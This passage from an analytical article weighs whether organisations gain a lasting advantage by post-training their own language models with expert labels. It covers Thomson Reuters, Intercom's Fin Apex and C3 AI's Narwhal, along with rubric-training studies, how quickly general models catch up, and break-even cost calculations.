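Thirty-five attorney-editors also compared Thomson with five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They wrote 3,035 tasks based on their daily work, 2,009 of them legal, and saw two anonymous answers side by side in random order. The table, based on figures in *Thomson*, shows how often they preferred each side, with ties making up the rest:

| Opponent | Legal: Thomson | Legal: opponent | General: Thomson | General: opponent |
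| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 29% | 59% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 64% | 28% | 43% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 33% | 47% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 26% | 46% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54% | 30% | 50% | 31% |

The lawyers' separate ratings suggest that they preferred Thomson on legal tasks mainly because its answers were more complete and useful. They scored it 5 to 10 points higher than the opponent out of 100 for completeness and 6 to 9 points higher for usefulness. For legal soundness, its score ranged from 1.2 points below the opponent's to 2.4 points above.

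Thomson could search the company's legal databases and Reuters news, while its opponents searched the web. The developers acknowledge this difference and describe the study as a comparison of complete systems. To measure the effect of the tools, they also compared the full system with reduced versions. On legal tasks, the lawyers preferred the full system to a version with only news search by 57% to 24%, which suggests that the databases matter a great deal. But they were almost evenly split, 41% to 40%, between the full system and the model on its own.

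These two results are hard to reconcile. News search may have drawn the model's answers away from the legal questions, or the databases may have added little that the lawyers noticed in a typical answer. If the model alone is as good as the full system, better tools can't explain its lead over the other companies' models. The study didn't compare Thomson without tools to those models without tools, which would have settled the question.

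The raters appear to be the company's own editors, which may also have helped Thomson, since it had learned from the company's publications and its lawyers' standards. Hiding the names of the systems prevents deliberate favouritism, but an editor may still prefer an answer that reads like the company's own work. Lawyers at other firms might rate Thomson's answers lower.

### $450,000 or $40 million

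Thomson's final training run took three weeks and cost less than $450,000 in computing. A team of at most 36 engineers and scientists developed the model in about three months, counting from their first experiments with Qwen3.5, and used no more than 368 NVIDIA B200 chips at a time. *Thomson* presents this as evidence that many institutions could build a competitive model of their own.

The whole programme cost about $40 million, roughly 90 times as much as the final run. That figure includes staff, experiments, expert pay and supplier contracts, but the report doesn't give the experts' share. Most of the money went on research and software that Thomson Reuters can reuse, so a second model should cost it much less. Another institution could copy the published methods and avoid some of the failed experiments, but it would still have to build its own tests, prepare its own archive and pay its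 own specialists.

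## How much of the custom advantage comes from experts, and how long it lasts

Bridgewater, Harvey and Thomson Reuters all ended up with better models than the ones they started from. But each company changed several things at once, and its specialists' judgement was only one of them. The table lists the usual changes and a comparison that would isolate each one:

| What a custom project changes | Comparison that isolates its effect |
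| --- | --- |
| Experts' labels, rubrics or edits | The same training with labels from crowd workers or an AI model |
| Private documents | A general model that can search the same documents |
| Usage records, such as past customer conversations | The same training without them |
| Training compute and algorithm | The same labels with a simpler recipe |
| Harness | Both models in the same harness |
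| Base model | The same training on a different open-weight model |

The separate effects don't simply add up. Take an invented project with two kinds of labels and two training recipes:

| Accuracy after training | Crowd labels | Expert labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain recipe | 60% | 68% |
| Improved recipe | 63% | 80% |

Expert labels add 8 points with the plain recipe and 17 with the improved one. The whole project gained 20 points, so the experts' share is 40% if the labels are added first and 85% if the recipe is improved first. Something similar may have happened at Bridgewater, where training on expert-checked labels beat the best prompted model only after the researchers changed the algorithm.

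### The experiment that would isolate the experts

The fair test described earlier, training identical models on experts' and crowd workers' labels, would isolate the experts' contribution here. It would also need a third set of labels from an AI model, the same compute and harness throughout, and several runs per set to reduce the effect of luck. A second version would give each group the same budget instead of the same number of tasks, since $100,000 buys far more crowd labels than expert ones.

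None of the three companies has published this experiment. Bridgewater came closest by training models on labels from non-experts, but Thinking Machines reports only that they performed poorly and gives no score.

Researchers at Scale AI have twice run part of the experiment, using rubrics. In the HealthBench comparison by Gunjal and colleagues, physicians' rubrics did about as well as rubrics that a model wrote from a reference answer. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, trained a small Qwen model on 1,864 questions in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics, with rubrics written by experts. They also trained it on 1,500 everyday prompts, with rubrics written by human annotators. The figures show how well the trained models did on human-written rubrics for new questions:

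| Source of the training reward | Expert questions | Everyday prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 33.6 | 55.4 |
| AI marks, no rubric | 36.7 | 58.8 |
| AI-written rubrics | 37.1 | 58.8 |
| Human-written rubrics | 39.2 | 61.0 |
| Human-written rubrics plus criteria an AI adds during training | 41.5 | 63.2 |

Models trained on human-written rubrics scored 2.1 points higher on the expert questions than those trained on AI-written rubrics, and 2.2 points higher on the everyday prompts. Specialist knowledge matters much less on the everyday prompts, so expertise may not be the main reason for the advantage. People also wrote the test rubrics, which probably helped the models trained on human rubrics on both sets. On GPQA-Diamond, which uses no rubrics, the model trained on experts' rubrics scored 36.2% and the one trained on AI-written rubrics scored 36.6%.

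For the last row, an AI model compared the trained model's new answers with older ones during training and turned the differences into extra criteria. These criteria added 2.3 points on the expert questions, about as much as replacing AI-written rubrics with the experts' did.

Neither study tried rubrics from crowd workers. Both depend on an AI grader, which may favour one kind of training. When Tkachenko and colleagues compared two AI rubric writers, they checked for this bias by having two other AI models regrade the final answers. The same method scored higher each time.

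### Fin Apex, a custom model trained on customers' conversations

Intercom, which makes customer-service software, got an advantage from a different kind of data, mainly records of customer-service conversations. Its AI agent, Fin, answers customers' questions for other businesses. In 2026 the company replaced the general model behind Fin with its own, Fin Apex 1.0, which it had trained on this data.

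According to benchmarks Intercom shared with VentureBeat, Apex resolved 73.1% of customers' issues without human help. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 both resolved 71.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 69.6%. Fin's website describes the lead over GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5 as 2.8%, which is the same two-point gap in relative terms (73.1 / 71.1 = 1.028). Over a million conversations, two points would mean 20,000 more resolved issues, and Intercom charges $0.99 for each.

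Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* gives a more dramatic example, in which a gaming company's resolution rate rose overnight from 68% to 75%. But Fin had recently been running on Claude Sonnet 4, an older model than those in the benchmark, so switching to any newer model would probably have produced some of that gain.

The training signal came largely from the customers, who don't need a qualification to know, for example, whether a refund has arrived. Shortly before Apex's release, Intercom's chief AI officer, Fergal Reid, explained the company's method on the podcast Chain of Thought. Intercom trains a model to predict whether an answer has resolved the customer's question, and uses that prediction as part of the reward. Other parts come from AI judges and measures of style, such as length and the number of bullet points.

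This measure has its own weaknesses. Intercom counts a "soft" resolution when a customer leaves without replying, but the customer may have given up. Customers explicitly confirm that the answer worked only 30–40% as often as they leave without replying. Intercom therefore checks that confirmed resolutions don't fall when it changes a model. Reid also reported that slower answers almost always lead to more resolutions, perhaps because customers think the bot has worked harder. Apex answers 0.6 seconds faster than its nearest competitor, so delay is unlikely to explain its lead.

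Even here, the custom model accounts for a small part of the product's improvement. Fin's resolution rate had already risen from about 30% to nearly 70% before Apex, and Reid attributed the vast majority of that to the systems around the main model, such as those that find and rank help articles. Fin reports 8.6% more confirmed resolutions with Apex 2.0 than with Apex 1.0, but the company changed the base model and the training data together, so this figure doesn't separate their effects.

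### Missing knowledge and missing judgement

If a model fails because it lacks information, the organisation's documents may be enough to fix it. Experts' verdicts are most useful when the model has the information but draws the wrong conclusion from it.

C3 AI, a business software company, mostly faced the first problem. Its engineers write code in a private system that general models have hardly seen. Delgoshaie, Vaddi and colleagues (2026), in *Why C3 AI Fine-Tunes Its Own Models*, tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 97 tasks that each required completing an empty function, and compared them with Narwhal, the company's own 27-billion-parameter model:

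| Setup | Tasks passed | Time per answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General models with one search of the documentation | 11% | 1–2 seconds |
| General models with tools and instructions for the platform | 60–61% | about 2 minutes |
| Narwhal | 74% | under 1 second |

A single search found relevant documents, but the models could make little use of them. With tools and more time, the models passed most of the tasks, so much of the gap came from knowledge they could pick up as they worked. Narwhal leads them by about 13 tasks, with a margin of error nearly as large, but its advantage in speed is much clearer.

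C3 built Narwhal's knowledge in two stages. It first continued the base model's pre-training on its own code. Performance on C3's work rose with each stronger base model but levelled off at around 75%. The team then collected questions that Narwhal answered badly, wrote a rubric for correct structure, syntax and use of the platform's functions, and trained the model with an AI grader. Narwhal's score on new questions rose from 65% to 83%, and its score on the coding test rose by 6 to 8 points.

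People who knew the platform had to write that rubric, and Delgoshaie and colleagues found that defining a correct answer was the hardest part of this stage. But a good manual could also explain the kind of thing the rubric covers. Bridgewater's investors, by contrast, supplied judgements that the model couldn't work out from the text. Given the Greenland story and the tariff story in full, it couldn't predict which one they would want.

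In a more controlled comparison, *MedMeta* (2026) had Google's Gemma and its medical version, MedGemma, write the conclusions of research reviews. When the models relied on memory, AI judges rated MedGemma's conclusions 0.4 points higher. When both could use source material, neither experts nor AI judges found a significant difference. The medical training had mainly improved recall of information that documents could also supply.

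An organisation can run a similar check before it pays for labels by giving a general model everything its experts would consult and enough time to use it. If the model still gets the answer wrong and the experts agree on the right one, the model probably lacks their judgement.

### Why an advantage could last

The best argument for a lasting advantage is that some standards are private. Bridgewater's investors have never published a list of the stories they ignore, so the next general model can't learn it from the web. This privacy protects the advantage only partly, because the firm, or a supplier it trusts, could put several hundred labelled examples in a general model's prompt. The argument is much weaker for professional standards that thousands of lawyers or doctors share.

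Custom models can also cost less to run. Intercom was spending perhaps $250,000 a month on a general model that summarised each customer's question before searching for an answer. It switched to a fine-tuned Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and saved almost all of that money. VentureBeat reports that Apex, a much larger model, costs about a fifth as much to run as the frontier models.

Owning the model also gives an organisation control over updates, which *Thomson* lists among the main reasons to build one. A law firm that has tested one version on thousands of contracts can keep using it, whereas an outside supplier may change or withdraw its model. Intercom wanted to control when Fin passes a conversation to a person. Reid described how a prompt can fill up with 50 special cases, which training can build into the model instead.

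The model will become outdated, but the labels, rubrics and tests can be reused. C3 has used its data with five successive base models, and Narwhal improved each time with no other change to the pre-training recipe. On this view, the lasting asset is the record of what the experts consider correct, provided their standard doesn't change.

### How quickly general models catch up

BloombergGPT (2023) is the usual warning that a custom model's advantage may not last. Bloomberg trained it from scratch on financial and general text. OpenAI released GPT-4, a general model, in the same month, and it soon did better on several public finance tests. BloombergGPT learned from documents, not from analysts' verdicts, so it is better evidence of how fast an advantage in knowledge can disappear than of how long an advantage from expert judgement lasts.

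In law, Harvey similarly reported in 2025 that in less than a year, seven models, once fitted into its software, had outscored the system it first benchmarked on its own legal test. Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports that general models' scores on that test rose from 60% for GPT-4o and its contemporaries to 90% for GPT-5's generation.

Newer comparisons mostly show the same pattern. *ELBench* (2026) tested two models that their developers had post-trained for education, and found that general models had matched or passed them within months through ordinary updates. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), which tests reasoning about real experiments, four science models averaged 25.0% and 24 general models averaged 37.3%. The second result is harder to interpret because the two groups differ in size and age as well as training.

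The results in *Thomson* allow a better comparison, since every model ran under the same conditions:

| Model | Law | All categories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-397B, Thomson's starting point | 73.3 | 73.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 76.1 | 75.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 78.1 | 77.2 |
| Thomson | 78.4 | 78.5 |

GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and had no training from Thomson Reuters. Switching from Qwen to GLM-5.2 would have given an organisation 4.8 of the 5.1 points that Thomson gained in law. *Thomson* estimates that its training made up for as much as seven months of progress by the leading AI companies. That is impressive for the money, but it also suggests that an organisation might get a similar result by waiting that long. Thomson Reuters could now train GLM-5.2 in the same way, though a stronger base model may improve less.

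### Rivals, lost skills and in-house tests

Competitors can buy professional expertise too, now that marketplaces such as Mercor sell to ordinary companies as well as AI developers. *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) describes training GLM-4.6 on 874 tasks from Mercor's experts in law, banking and consulting. The share of test assignments the model completed at the first attempt nearly doubled from 3.8%. If long tasks cost between $450 and $1,200 each, as estimated earlier, a rival could order a similar set for roughly $400,000 to $1 million. Mercor created both the training tasks and the test, and it didn't try cheaper labels, so the result can't show how much the experts' seniority mattered.

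A rival can't order Bridgewater's taste in news this way, although it could hire some of Bridgewater's investors.

Specialised training can also weaken skills it wasn't meant to change. Thomson Reuters' early attempts at light fine-tuning improved the target tasks but weakened other abilities, according to Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*. The later, more careful project had the same problem partway through. *Thomson* includes scores for Snowdon, a version of Qwen trained only to follow new values, partly through experts' edits. Its political neutrality score rose from 51.5 to 85.3, but its robustness score fell from 66.7 to 42.2 and its score on Harvey's legal benchmark fell from 70.6 to 56.3. The finished Thomson model recovered all of the legal loss and most of the robustness loss.

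Specialist training can even make a model worse in its own field. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama 3.1 8B, understood medical jargon less well than the general model and was more overconfident about it. A small, older model like this may be easier to damage than a current one. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) suggests mixing specialist text into pre-training from the start, which reduced forgetting in chemistry, music and mathematics. Most organisations don't pre-train their own models, but they can mix general text into later training, as Thomson Reuters did.

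These losses are easy to miss when an organisation tests only the work it trained for. The Decoder notes that Bridgewater's figures come from an internal evaluation. That is a reasonable way to test whether the model suits Bridgewater, but it doesn't show that the model understands finance better in general. For a fairer test, an organisation could set aside the questions before training, have the answers graded by experts who labelled none of the data, and include some unrelated tasks. It could rerun the test whenever a new general model appears, with a prompt rewritten for that model.

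### When expert training is worth paying for

Sequoia Capital's *When (and How) to Post-Train Your Own AI Models* recommends starting with prompts and then adding document retrieval, since both take much less time than post-training. Retrieval is also easier to keep current when the facts change often, as tax rates do. Waiting to post-train makes sense if each new general model does clearly better on the organisation's own test, which wasn't the case at Bridgewater.

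Expert training is worth considering when those options have stopped helping and the experts agree with one another well enough to define a target. The model must also already succeed at the task some of the time. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* warns that a model with a 0% success rate can't improve this way, because there are no good answers to reinforce. It also advises making tasks hard to guess, for example by splitting broad categories into narrower ones. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question gets the reward half the time, and training then reinforces reasoning that had nothing to do with the answer.

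Finally, a custom model needs enough of the same kind of work to be useful, but it needn't do all of an organisation's work. Lorica reports that Thomson handles only 5–10% of the AI processing in CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' legal assistant, mainly analysing large document collections. General models still do much of the rest.

The basic break-even calculation is

number of tasks = project cost / saving per task

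A $500,000 project that saves $0.05 a task pays for itself after 10 million tasks. Thomson Reuters' entire $40 million programme would need 800 million tasks at the same saving. The table assumes a million tasks a month and adds two common complications to the $500,000 project:

| Assumptions | Time to break even |
| --- | --- |
| Saving of $0.05 a task | 10 months |
| The same, with $10,000 a month for testing and maintenance | 12.5 months |
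| The same, but the general model becomes $0.03 cheaper per task after five months | 35 months |

In the last case, the saving falls to $0.02 a task, and maintenance costs half of that. By then, the base model would probably be several generations old.

Better answers can save more money than cheaper ones. If the custom model makes two fewer mistakes in every 100 tasks and each mistake costs $5 to fix, that adds $0.10 to the saving on each task. The project then breaks even after about 3.3 million tasks, not counting maintenance. A better general model could remove this extra $0.10 saving, even if its price stayed the same.

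The experts' fees may never pay off, even if the project as a whole does. Suppose the fees account for $300,000 of the $500,000, and the same model trained on AI labels would cost the same to run but make one more mistake in every 100 tasks. The experts then save $0.05 a task, so their fees pay off after six million tasks. If AI labels would have worked equally well, the fees never pay off.
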